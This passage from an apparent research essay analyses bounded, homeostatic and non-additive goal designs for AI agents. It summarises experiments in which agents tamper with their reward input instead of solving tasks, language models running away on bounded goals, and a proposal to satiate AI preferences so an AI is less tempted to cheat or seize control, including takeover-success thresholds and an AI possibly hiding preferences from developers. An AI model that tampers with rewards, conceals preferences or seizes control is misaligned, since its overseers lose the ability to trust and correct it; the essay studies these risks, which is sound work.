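Keeping a state gets harder with time. If the car stays pink at each step with probability 0.999, the chance that it stays pink for 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 0.95 probability of keeping the car pink for 1,000 steps, the agent has to reduce its failure rate from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 20,000. For a million steps, the rate can be no higher than about one in 20 million. If the goal has no end date, the car will almost certainly lose its colour eventually at any constant failure rate above zero. An instruction to keep one car pink can therefore give an agent reason to post guards, build backups and control anyone who might interfere.

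An end date reduces this pressure. Flint suggests one for a different reason, that every physical system eventually decays and so can only tend towards its target up to some time T.

Designers can also permit lapses as long as the agent repairs them. Suppose the car still loses its colour with probability 0.001 per step, and the agent restores it with probability 0.02 per step. In the long run, the car is pink for

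0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 95%

of the time. The failure rate that gave only a 37% chance of 1,000 unbroken steps is good enough for this goal, even with slow repairs. Flint's definition fits the version with repairs, because it requires a system to return to its target after a disturbance. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but nothing brings back a drop that escapes, so Flint does not count the bottle as an optimizing system. However, an agent that maximizes the share of time the car is pink would not stop at 95%.

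### Goals as preferred distributions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, replaces the target region with a probability distribution. The agent has a preferred distribution C, which gives high probability to the states or observations it is meant to have. For each plan a, it predicts a distribution Q over states s, and it favours plans with low expected free energy:

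G(a) = KL(Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

The first term, called risk, is the KL divergence between the predicted and preferred states. The second, called ambiguity, is the average unpredictability (entropy) of the observations o that each state produces. Ambiguity is zero if the agent can see the state directly.

Suppose an agent can see whether the car is pink, and its preferred distribution gives "pink" a probability of 0.95. The table compares three plans.

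| Chance of a pink car | Divergence from C (lower is better) | Average log-preference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.021 | −0.346 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.199 |
| 0.999 | 0.046 | −0.054 |

An agent that minimizes the divergence picks the plan with a 0.95 chance of a pink car and even prefers a 0.90 chance to a 0.999 chance, so it has no reason to pursue extra certainty. It also isn't maximizing the expected utility of a pink car, which would be highest at one end of the range of probabilities unless the agent were indifferent to whether the car is pink. The drawback is that it deliberately fails one time in twenty, like the broomstick with an upper limit on its chance of success.

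An agent that maximizes the average of ln C picks the plan with a 0.999 chance, as an ordinary maximizer would. More generally, according to *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), maximizing the log-preference makes the possible futures as narrow as possible, while matching a preferred distribution keeps them as broad as the goal allows.

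The restraint also depends on how spread out the preferences are. Da Costa and colleagues make C(s) proportional to exp(β × reward). With a reward of 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, the preferred probability of "pink" is 0.95 when β is about 2.9, and 0.99995 when β is 10. They proved that as β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that leaves future states most uncertain. In this limit, and in an environment the agent understands perfectly, standard active inference makes the best choices only when planning one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version, does so over any finite number of steps.

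The five plans from the first section show what happens without a base distribution. Suppose each plan leads to its own outcome with certainty, and C is proportional to exp(0.5 × proxy score). The usual rule gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), and here exp(−G) equals C. Plan E gets 59%. It got only 11% under the soft-optimal policy with the same β, because that policy took into account how rarely people choose E. If the agent samples plans using the usual rule, its average hidden cost is about 60. The standard version takes the most probable action, so it always chooses E.

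### Are log-preferences rewards under another name?

Da Costa and colleagues, who include active inference's originator, Karl Friston, accept that a log-preference can be read as a reward function and the reverse. Advocates nevertheless often present the theory as a way to do without rewards. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, go further than Da Costa and colleagues, arguing that choosing the preferred distribution is effectively designing a reward function. They point out that many applications give the agent the reward from a standard task as one of its observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives preferences from rewards, but notes that an active inference agent can choose actions without being given any, since it can act to reduce its uncertainty.

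Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two methods differ in where they encode value. Control as inference, a version of reinforcement learning, infers which actions are likely if the agent behaves optimally. It represents optimality with a separate variable, so the agent's model of the world stays unbiased. Active inference builds preferences into the model as a prior over observations, so the model predicts preferred observations more often than the evidence supports. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) still cites this as the main difference.

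Active inference and control as inference differ in behaviour as well as terminology. In the formulation by Millidge and colleagues, an active inference agent maximizes its average log-preference plus the information it expects to gain about the state of the world. Control as inference has no such information term and explores only at random. For outcomes that are certain, log-preferences work like rewards. The information term depends on the agent's uncertainty, so no reward for outcomes alone can reproduce it.

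Giving an agent a target state does not necessarily make it more restrained. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. Only 6 of the 256 possible four-move sequences succeed. Agents that had a separate target for each step, and put nearly all their preference on that target, succeeded every time from the eighth episode on. Agents that had only the final target sometimes gave higher ratings to failing sequences they had rarely tried than to successful ones.

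A made-up example shows why. Let the preferred distribution give the final square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent on a known four-move route to the final square is certain to be on the wrong square after each of the first three moves. Each of those moves adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the risk, and the last adds about 0.1, for a total of 13.9. On an untried route, the agent might consider all nine squares equally likely after every move. Each move then adds only 1.9, for a total of 7.6, because a vague prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square. Torresan and colleagues see this as an extra drive to explore. Such a drive would be worrying in a mild agent, since designers know least about plans nobody has tried.

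### When the agent can't be sure of reaching the region

If some plan is certain to end in the target region, the agent only needs to tell success from failure. Usually no plan is certain, so the agent has to decide which uncertain plan is better. The obvious method is to pick the plan most likely to succeed, but this is the same as maximizing expected utility with a utility of 1 inside the region and 0 outside, which is what the pink-car maximizer does.

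Distance from the target is the main alternative to probability of success. Torresan and colleagues used it for their softer preferences, which gave more probability to squares closer to the target. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a robot has to put a vase inside a marked circle. One plan succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the vase two metres outside. Another always leaves it five centimetres outside. The first plan is more likely to succeed, but it leaves the vase an average of 80 centimetres from the circle, compared with five for the second. The circle alone doesn't determine which plan is better, so designers have to supply a ranking.

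Scoring the robot by distance from the circle does not remove its incentive to make success more certain either. Every point inside the circle has a distance of zero, so a robot with perfect control could stop at the edge. If its arm shakes, it can lower the average distance by aiming further inside, steadying the arm, or clearing the room of people who might bump into it.

Even Flint's definition sometimes relies on a ranking. In one of the essay's examples, a person is trying to make money, and the target is a high bank balance. Flint notes that this target is a continuous gradient with no upper limit, so describing it as a region does not bound it.

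An agent could avoid ranking uncertain plans by accepting only those that are certain to succeed, as in Simon's procedure, but it might find no such plan. If it instead accepted any plan whose chance of success met a threshold, it would again face the satisficer's problem of choosing among the plans that pass.

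## Do homeostatic goals make agents stop?

An agent with a homeostatic goal tries to keep some variable near a desired level, as a body does with its temperature. Too much counts as a failure as well as too little, which limits what the agent can gain but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. It may still work without limit to protect what it has, or tamper with the measurement. In one 2026 experiment, agents kept their needs satisfied without doing their task.

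### Reward as a fall in drive

The set point is the desired level of a variable, and the drive measures how far the variable is from it. In papers from 2011 and 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used this idea to build a theory of learning called homeostatic reinforcement learning. In their theory, the reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the choice of rewards to the designer.

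Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. For internal variables hᵢ with set points hᵢ*,

d(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^m)^(1/n), and reward = d(before) − d(after).

The exponents m and n are adjustable. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point.

Suppose an agent regulates a single variable, such as blood sugar in arbitrary units, with a set point of 10 and a starting level of 4. If the drive is the distance from the set point, it starts at 6. If reward is the reduction in drive, the agent gains 6 in total by eating until it reaches 10, whether in one meal or several. If it goes on to 13, it loses 3. Starving first leaves the total at 6, because the agent loses 2 by falling from 4 to 2 and then gains 8 by rising from 2 to 10.

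The intermediate drives always cancel:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. Because a drive is never negative, the total can't exceed the starting drive.

The sum also reveals a weakness. It depends only on where the agent ends up, so an agent that starves for 1,000 steps and eats on the last one earns as much as an agent that eats at once. Discounting fixes this by multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, eating at once is still worth 6, but waiting five steps reduces this to 6 × 0.9⁵ = 3.54. For a task without an end, the discounted total is

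d₀ − (1 − γ) × (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

Maximizing reward is now equivalent to minimizing the discounted sum of drives. Keramati and Gutkin proved this, and their proof requires discounting. Total reward still cannot exceed 6, because discounting only subtracts from that figure.

The agent still chooses actions by maximizing expected reward with a standard learning algorithm, so the theory changes the shape of the utility function but stays within the expected utility framework.

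That shape can still make behaviour milder. With m = 4 and n = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the setpoint. If the setpoint is 10, moving from 4 to 5 earns a reward of 36 − 25 = 11, while moving from 9 to 10 earns 1. The agent also becomes risk-averse. Starting at 4, a guaranteed gain of 3 units earns 36 − 9 = 27, while an even chance of gaining 6 units or nothing has an expected reward of 18.

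Reaching the set point doesn't make such an agent passive, because it learns to act before a disturbance arrives. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an animal learned to shiver when a bell warned of coming cold, raising its temperature above the set point in advance so that the cold would do less harm. Yoshida and colleagues describe fever as a similar detour, in which a body moves further from one set point to get back to another.

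### Too much and too little

A designer can penalize deviations on both sides of the set point or only shortages. The maximum reward is the same, but the incentives differ. Suppose the set point is 10 and the variable falls by 1 each step. If only shortages are penalized, an agent gains from filling up to 13, because its drive then stays at zero for three steps. With a penalty on both sides, 13 is as bad as 7. Even then, the agent may hoard food in a pantry, since the penalty applies to the variable and not to stored food.

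The five plans from the first section show the difference if the variable is the proxy score, the set point is 5, and the drive is the distance between the score and the set point.

| Plan | Score | Drive, both sides penalized | Drive, shortage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The two-sided agent picks the harmless plan B and ranks the disastrous plan E last. The shortage-only agent is indifferent among B, C, D and E, like a satisficer with a threshold of 5.

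The two-sided drive also improves on an aspiration for the average score. A lottery between A and E can average exactly 5, which would satisfy an agent that only needs that average. For a homeostatic agent, each outcome's deviation from the set point counts, so the lottery has an expected drive of 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 5 = 3.75, compared with 0 for B. But the set point has to be right. At 10 the agent would choose E, and at 9 it would be indifferent between D and E.

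### The case for several homeostatic goals

Pihlakas and the research collaboration Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argue that AI agents should have many homeostatic goals. Organisms keep temperature, hunger and social contact within tolerable ranges, and too much of any of these harms the need it was meant to serve, whereas for a paperclip maximizer, more paperclips are never worse. An agent with several needs also has a reason to stop pursuing one once it is satisfied and attend to the others.

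A simple example supports the part of this argument about lower stakes. An agent 1 unit from its set point can gain at most 1, however ambitious its plan. Suppose a drastic plan has a 90% chance of bringing it to the set point and a 10% chance of leaving it 50 units away. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 49 = −4, so the agent does better by doing nothing. An agent that valued every additional unit could favor a similar gamble if the prize were large enough.

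In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta reserve homeostasis, where a goal has a set point, for biological needs and similar end goals. For open-ended means such as money, they recommend diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built eight simulated environments around these ideas to expose failures such as maximizing a goal that should be bounded or depleting a shared resource.

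### Tests on language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on the same themes using only text. Each model played 10 games of 100 steps in each test. At every step, it received the current levels and its rewards, then output the amounts to consume or harvest.

With one homeostatic variable, both models mostly kept the level close to its target despite random fluctuations. With two independent variables, each with a target of 100, they often began well and then pushed one far too high. In one game, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 at nearly every turn until it was requesting 325 units at once, and the level finished 10,978 above the target. The model could have let the level drift by waiting.

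Another test had two resources without upper limits but with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep the totals balanced. Each model could harvest 10 units per step. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon took only the first resource and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Results improved with an explicit hint to balance the two resources, but GPT-4o mini still ended one game with totals of 125 and 1,105.

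The remaining test involved potatoes that regrew faster when more were left in the ground. GPT-4o mini let them reach the maximum and then harvested too few, sometimes cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 for no reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many, which slowed their regrowth.

It is hard to judge how often the models failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples and raw logs but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and a game that overshoots on one variable can cancel out a game that overshoots on the other. A count of failed games would have avoided this problem. They do report that some games went well to the end, and that a model that started to run away usually did not recover.

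The cause is also uncertain. The models may have imitated their own recent replies, fallen back on a habit of maximizing, or been influenced by training that combined different rewards linearly. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours self-imitation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one goal. The feedback also included a reward for consuming, as well as penalties for deviation. That reward may have encouraged excess, but it can't be the whole explanation if the models coped with a similar reward when there was only one variable.

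Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. More importantly, they were given homeostatic goals in a prompt, not trained on homeostatic rewards. The tests therefore measure how well a model sticks to a bounded goal it has been given. Testing whether a homeostatic reward produces a restrained agent would require training one on that reward.

### Satisfied agents that did not do their task

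*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) did this in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all the time allowed.

Metoyer added three needs: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each ranged from 0 to 1, began at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step. Seeing a new view, picking up an object or changing the state of a door lowered the matching need. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent received any fall in drive as extra reward. A need could not fall below zero, so this drive penalized only shortage.

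The experiments distinguished two ways to exploit such a reward. *Farming* means repeating a rewarding event in the world, such as dropping a key in order to pick it up again. *Wireheading* means tampering with the reward's input. To make this possible, Metoyer gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero.

By the telescoping sum, neither exploit lets an agent earn more than 0.75 from its needs, even if it resets them at every step. An agent that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75 overall. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, in every layout and at every growth rate used in training, an agent could earn more than this by solving the task. In the best solutions found with the reset available, the agent used it once or twice, then finished the task, and earned at least 1.46.

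The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how many of 20 training runs solved the task in each setting. Normalization is an optional step in which PPO takes each batch of experience and rescales its estimates of how good each action was.

| Task, growth of needs per step, normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 20 | 1 |
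| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, the reset cut successful runs from 71 to 2 out of 80. Agents with the reset collected 93–96% of the discounted reward available from their needs, but less than half of the best solutions' total reward. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

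The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than chance, so the results don't establish that they learned to prefer tampering. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour was already good enough. An agent choosing evenly among seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. Frequent small rewards for relief might then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that most agents reached the goal by chance early on and never learned to do so reliably.

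The satisfaction signal helped as long as the agent couldn't fake it. In DoorKey with normalization on, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, all 20 succeeded when slow-growing needs were added, and 1 succeeded when agents could also reset those needs. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding agents for useful steps such as picking up the key. Agents learned no faster with needs that grew back than with needs that stayed satisfied. The need to see new views guided exploration less well than a standard novelty bonus.

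A large enough penalty for pressing the reset made the agent complete the task again. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too low. This remedy has limited use because a designer has to detect every act of tampering to penalize it, and an agent that finds its own way to tamper is unlikely to report it.

Farming was less consistent. In DoorKey with normalization on and no reset available, the number of runs that ended in farming rose from 0 of 20 when needs grew by 1/160 per step to 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming was a bad strategy even by the agents' own reward, because picking up the key again and again satisfied one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers received between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs. Farming disappeared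 when Metoyer turned normalization off, and in KeyCorridor agents farmed only early in training.

A comparison with an unbounded reward supports part of the case for homeostasis. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every event, with no needs and no ceiling, the agent farmed it in all 20 runs, even without normalization. The runs averaged about 297 pick-ups and a bonus of 77 per episode, far more than the task itself could give. A ceiling removes this incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour the reward favours.

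Metoyer recorded the predictions in advance, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed, including one that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. The calculations about the best solutions came afterwards. The experiments used one algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout, on two small tasks. A software bug also hid door events during the first episode in each training environment. A stronger learner might well find the solutions that use the reset once and then complete the task.

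Penalizing excess would probably not have helped, because a reset takes a need exactly to its set point. The same applies to real sensors. For example, a heating system that can warm its own thermometer can reach its target reading while the house is still freezing.

### Securing a capped reward

Even without tampering, capping an agent's reward does not limit the effort it spends getting close to the cap. A maximizer will keep working to make reaching its set point slightly more certain.

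The need to stay at the set point gives an agent a further incentive to act. Suppose an agent at its set point faces a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step that its food supply will fail for good and leave it 6 units short. With γ = 0.999, this risk lowers its expected discounted reward by about 3. Building a more secure supply that cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the loss to 0.55, a gain of almost 2.5. This may give the agent a strong motive to guard food or remove competitors even when it is not hungry.

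With γ = 0.9, the same improvement is worth only about 0.05. Discounting the future steeply weakens the motive to secure supplies, but it also makes the agent neglect slow problems that its designers may want it to prevent. A designer could instead add a drive to limit effort, so that overwork counts as a deviation, as hunger does, and the agent has to weigh tiredness against its other drives.

### Weighing one drive against another

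An agent with several drives has to decide which deviations matter more. Suppose one plan leaves it 6 units short of food but with enough water, and another leaves it 4 units short of each. If the drives add up, the first plan is better, with a total of 6 compared with 8. If the combined drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, the second is better, at √32 ≈ 5.7 compared with 6. The set points alone don't determine which plan is better, so the designer has to supply a combined measure, which ranks every state the agent could be in.

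The formula can also make one need reduce the reward for meeting another. With m = 4 and n = 2, a meal that takes the agent from 6 to 5 units short of food gives a reward of 11 if the agent has enough water, but only about 7 if it is also 6 units short of water. Yoshida and colleagues note that this kind of competition between needs has been observed in behavioural experiments. In an artificial agent, this competition is a design choice, and a different formula would give a different order of priorities.

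The weights matter most when a drive represents someone else's welfare. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Either agent's energy could be high or low, and high energy dropped to low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent ate. When the first agent cared only about its own energy, it almost never shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when its drive became

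own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

Yoshida and Man set the weight on the partner's drive to 0.5. In their simulation, an agent's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when its energy is high. If a well-fed agent passes food to a hungry partner, it lowers the partner's drive by about 2.95 but runs a 10% risk of raising its own by the same amount. For an agent that looks one step ahead, sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the weight is above 0.1. A homeostatic agent with no drive for other people's needs has no reason to leave them anything, however modest its own needs are.

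### Satisfying preferences that are cheap to satisfy

A related proposal applies satiation to preferences that an AI has acquired by accident. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares these preferences to hunger. A hungry person may lie or steal to eat, but hunger is harmless in someone with enough food. Training might similarly leave an AI with an unintended desire for high scores. Developers could give it a high score after each task unless they caught it undermining their control, so that it would have less reason to cheat or rebel.

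To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI choices between a guaranteed reward and, for instance, a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that developers can easily provide. They would adjust the reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that amount throughout deployment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The reward could be a reward score used to update a copy of the model that nobody deploys.

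In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would try to seize control only if its chance of success were greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying it. If it were 90% confident, the threshold would be about 89%. This limit is stronger than the ceiling in Metoyer's experiments because the AI loses its payment if the developers catch it. But the limit depends on the AI trusting the developers and on the developers noticing misconduct.

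Redwood Research does not expect the method to work indefinitely, since a vastly more powerful AI could be almost certain of success. A satisfied AI might also put in less effort, and training it to work harder might make it more difficult to satisfy. The more serious danger is that satisfying one motive leaves others to determine the AI's behavior. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first could mean that the second determines most of what it does, although the AI would still have its high scores to lose.

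Developers also have to find out what an AI wants. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other. It generally denied having such preferences, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because an AI might hide a preference it expects its developers to disapprove of.

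## What changes when values do not simply add up?

A reinforcement learning agent usually sums its results across goals, its scores across possible outcomes (weighted by probability), and its rewards over time. Replacing any of these sums can change which plan ranks first, but it doesn't make the agent pursue that plan any less hard. If the proxy scores of the five plans are certain, plan E has the highest average, median and worst-case score, so an agent that maximizes any of these picks E. Restraint still has to come from a choice rule that doesn't always take the top plan, or from a ceiling on what the agent can gain.

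### Across goals

Suppose one plan scores 9 on one goal and 1 on another, while a second plan scores 5 on both.

| Rule | (9, 1) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 9 | 25 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4.47 |
| Maximum | 9 | 5 |

The plans are equal when values are summed. The balanced plan ranks higher by the minimum, the product or the sum of square roots, while the lopsided plan ranks higher by the maximum.

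In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue that a weighted sum cannot express every preference people have, such as a concern for fair results. A weighted sum can also hide the reasons for a choice. If a robot breaks a vase, a single score might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner could then dispute the estimated risk or the priority given to the dog's safety over the vase.

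Rules that favour balance can also protect against a badly chosen weight. Suppose the agent with five plans can see the hidden cost and has a second goal, safety, which equals 10 minus that cost. Its designers mistakenly multiply safety by 0.01. Plan E then scores 10 on the task and −0.9 on safety, so its sum of 9.1 is still the highest, but its minimum of −0.9 is the lowest. An agent that maximizes the minimum picks A or B, the two harmless plans, which both have a minimum of 0.1. This works only because the designers listed safety as a goal, since a harm they left out would not affect the minimum.

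Comparing plans by their minimum score also requires a common scale for the goals. Measuring the first goal in units ten times as large turns (9, 1) and (5, 5) into (0.9, 1) and (0.5, 5), and the lopsided plan now has the higher minimum. Comparing them by the product of their scores keeps the original order, but requires a meaningful zero for each goal.

None of these rules says when to stop. An agent at (5, 5) that maximizes the minimum gains nothing by raising one goal alone, but it would still prefer (500, 500). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of such rules, which are easier to use in learning. For results J₁, J₂ and so on, its soft maximum is

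Σ Jᵢ × exp(αJᵢ) / Σ exp(αJᵢ).

Changing α to −α gives a soft minimum, which can fall as one goal increases. With α = 1 and the first goal fixed at 1, increasing the second from 1 to 2 raises the soft minimum from 1 to 1.27, but increasing it further to 10 lowers the soft minimum back to almost exactly 1. The agent therefore has a reason not to push one goal far ahead of the other. It has no such reason if it can raise both, since adding 100 to each goal adds 100 to the soft minimum.

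*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than gains. One loss-averse function counts a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ. Gaining 3 on one goal then adds 1.4, while losing 3 on another subtracts 19.1, so the agent will rarely sacrifice one goal for another.

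In later tests, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas compared a loss-averse rule called SFELLA with a threshold-based method and with MORE, another conservative rule. SFELLA avoided some problems of the threshold method and responded more to rewards than MORE did. In a foraging task with a new resource that never ran out, it collected more of that resource with very little loss to the old one. This is a good result for balancing goals, but it gives little evidence about restraint, since the agent did well by taking more.

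Thresholds can also make an agent with several goals satisfice. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that turn to other goals once one has reached a suitable level. Some use a hard threshold, and others give a goal less weight as its total rises. Such an agent stops pursuing one goal because it has others to pursue. If every goal has diminishing returns but no upper limit, the agent can keep raising all of them in turn.

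Designers also have to decide whether to apply the rule to each outcome or to the averages. Suppose an agent with two goals can choose a coin toss that scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), or a plan that always scores (4, 4). The coin toss averages (5, 5), so the minimum of its averages is 5, compared with 4 for the certain plan. But every toss fails one goal completely, so the average of its minimums is 0. Vamplew and colleagues recommend applying the rule to averages when only long-run results matter, and to each outcome when every attempt matters. Averaging the minimums is still ordinary expected utility, but taking the minimum of the averages is not, and it would let an agent satisfy its goals on average with plans that always fail one of them.

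### Across probabilities

Rank-dependent utility changes how probabilities count. The economist John Quiggin proposed a version in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a related theory. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and values a gamble at

u₁ + Σ r(probability of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last. It starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the agent is pessimistic and gives bad outcomes more weight.

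With r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equal to money, the formula reproduces both choices in the Allais problem from the first section, even though no expected utility maximizer could make both. The lottery with a 1% chance of nothing is worth about $2,393, less than the certain $2,400. But a 33% chance of $2,500 is worth about $591.60, slightly more than the $590.40 for a 34% chance of $2,400.

Quantile maximization goes further and judges a gamble by a single point in its distribution. For a fraction τ, the agent finds the lowest result z such that the chance of getting z or less is at least τ, and picks the plan with the highest z. With τ = 0.5, it maximizes the median. Rostek treats maximizing the worst result (τ = 0) and maximizing the best result (τ = 1) as the extreme cases. The next table compares a 51% chance of 10, and otherwise nothing, with a guaranteed 6.

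| Rule | Value of the gamble | Value of the certain 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.1 | 6 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p^1.3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Worst result | 0 | 6 |
| Median | 10 | 6 |
| Best result | 10 | 6 |

The median maximizer takes the gamble and ignores the 49% chance of nothing. It would still take the gamble if the 49% were a chance of losing a million, because it only needs to know whether a plan's other results are better or worse than the median, not by how much. Rostek considers this an advantage for outcomes such as careers or school grades, which have an order but no obvious distances between them. She advises against the rule when the spread of outcomes matters, such as when a rare outcome could be a disaster.

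Ignoring small probabilities also has benefits. A median maximizer places no value on the gamble from the section on satisficing, which has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. And if its utility is 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, every plan with more than a 50% chance of success has a median of 1, so it has no reason to raise a 0.999 chance to 0.9999. With τ = 0.05, the same is true of every plan with more than a 95% chance of success. Like a satisficer, the agent then needs some way to choose among the plans that meet the threshold. This restraint depends on the utility having a maximum that the agent can reach. If its utility is instead the number of pink cars, it will make the median number as high as it can.

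Quantile maximization differs from quantilization, though the two are easy to confuse. A quantile maximizer ranks actions by a chosen quantile of each action's distribution of results. It needs no base distribution over actions, and it takes the highest-ranked action instead of drawing from a top fraction. A median maximizer therefore always picks E, which the quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only 2% of the time.

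### Across time

Some goals depend on the total at the end of a task. An agent told to collect exactly three apples should take another if it has two, but not if it has three. Standard methods ignore this difference. They use the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus the value of what follows, so the agent doesn't need to track what it has already earned. The equation no longer holds when the value of the total is not simply the total itself.

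Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, make the past total part of the state. They call it the "stock". If the target is three apples, the stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, so the agent aims for a final value of 0. With a discount factor γ, the update is

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

The division keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. The basic method then repeats three steps:

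1. For each state, stock and action, estimate the whole distribution of future rewards, not just its average.
2. Add the current stock to this distribution, and pick the action that does best on the chosen objective.
3. Update the estimates, assuming that the agent will act on these choices from the next step on.

The method works for tasks with a fixed end if the objective meets two conditions. First, it must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do at least as well when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying every total by the discount factor must not reverse a preference. For endless tasks with discounting, the proofs also require that small changes in the totals cause only proportionally small changes in the objective.

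| Objective | Task with a fixed end | Endless task with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average total | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest chance of exceeding a target | Yes | Can fail |
| No chance of a negative total | Yes, without discounting | No guarantee |
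| Totals split evenly between 0 and 1 | No | No |

The failure in the fifth row comes from delay. Suppose an agent can leave with a reward of 1 or wait, and any total above 0 counts as success. Discounting shrinks a delayed reward but never to 0, so waiting one more step always looks as good as leaving, and the agent may wait forever.

The last objective breaks the first condition. Getting 0 for certain and getting 1 for certain are equally far from an even split, but a coin toss between them matches it exactly. The preferred distributions in active inference, such as a 95% chance of a pink car, can break the condition in the same way.

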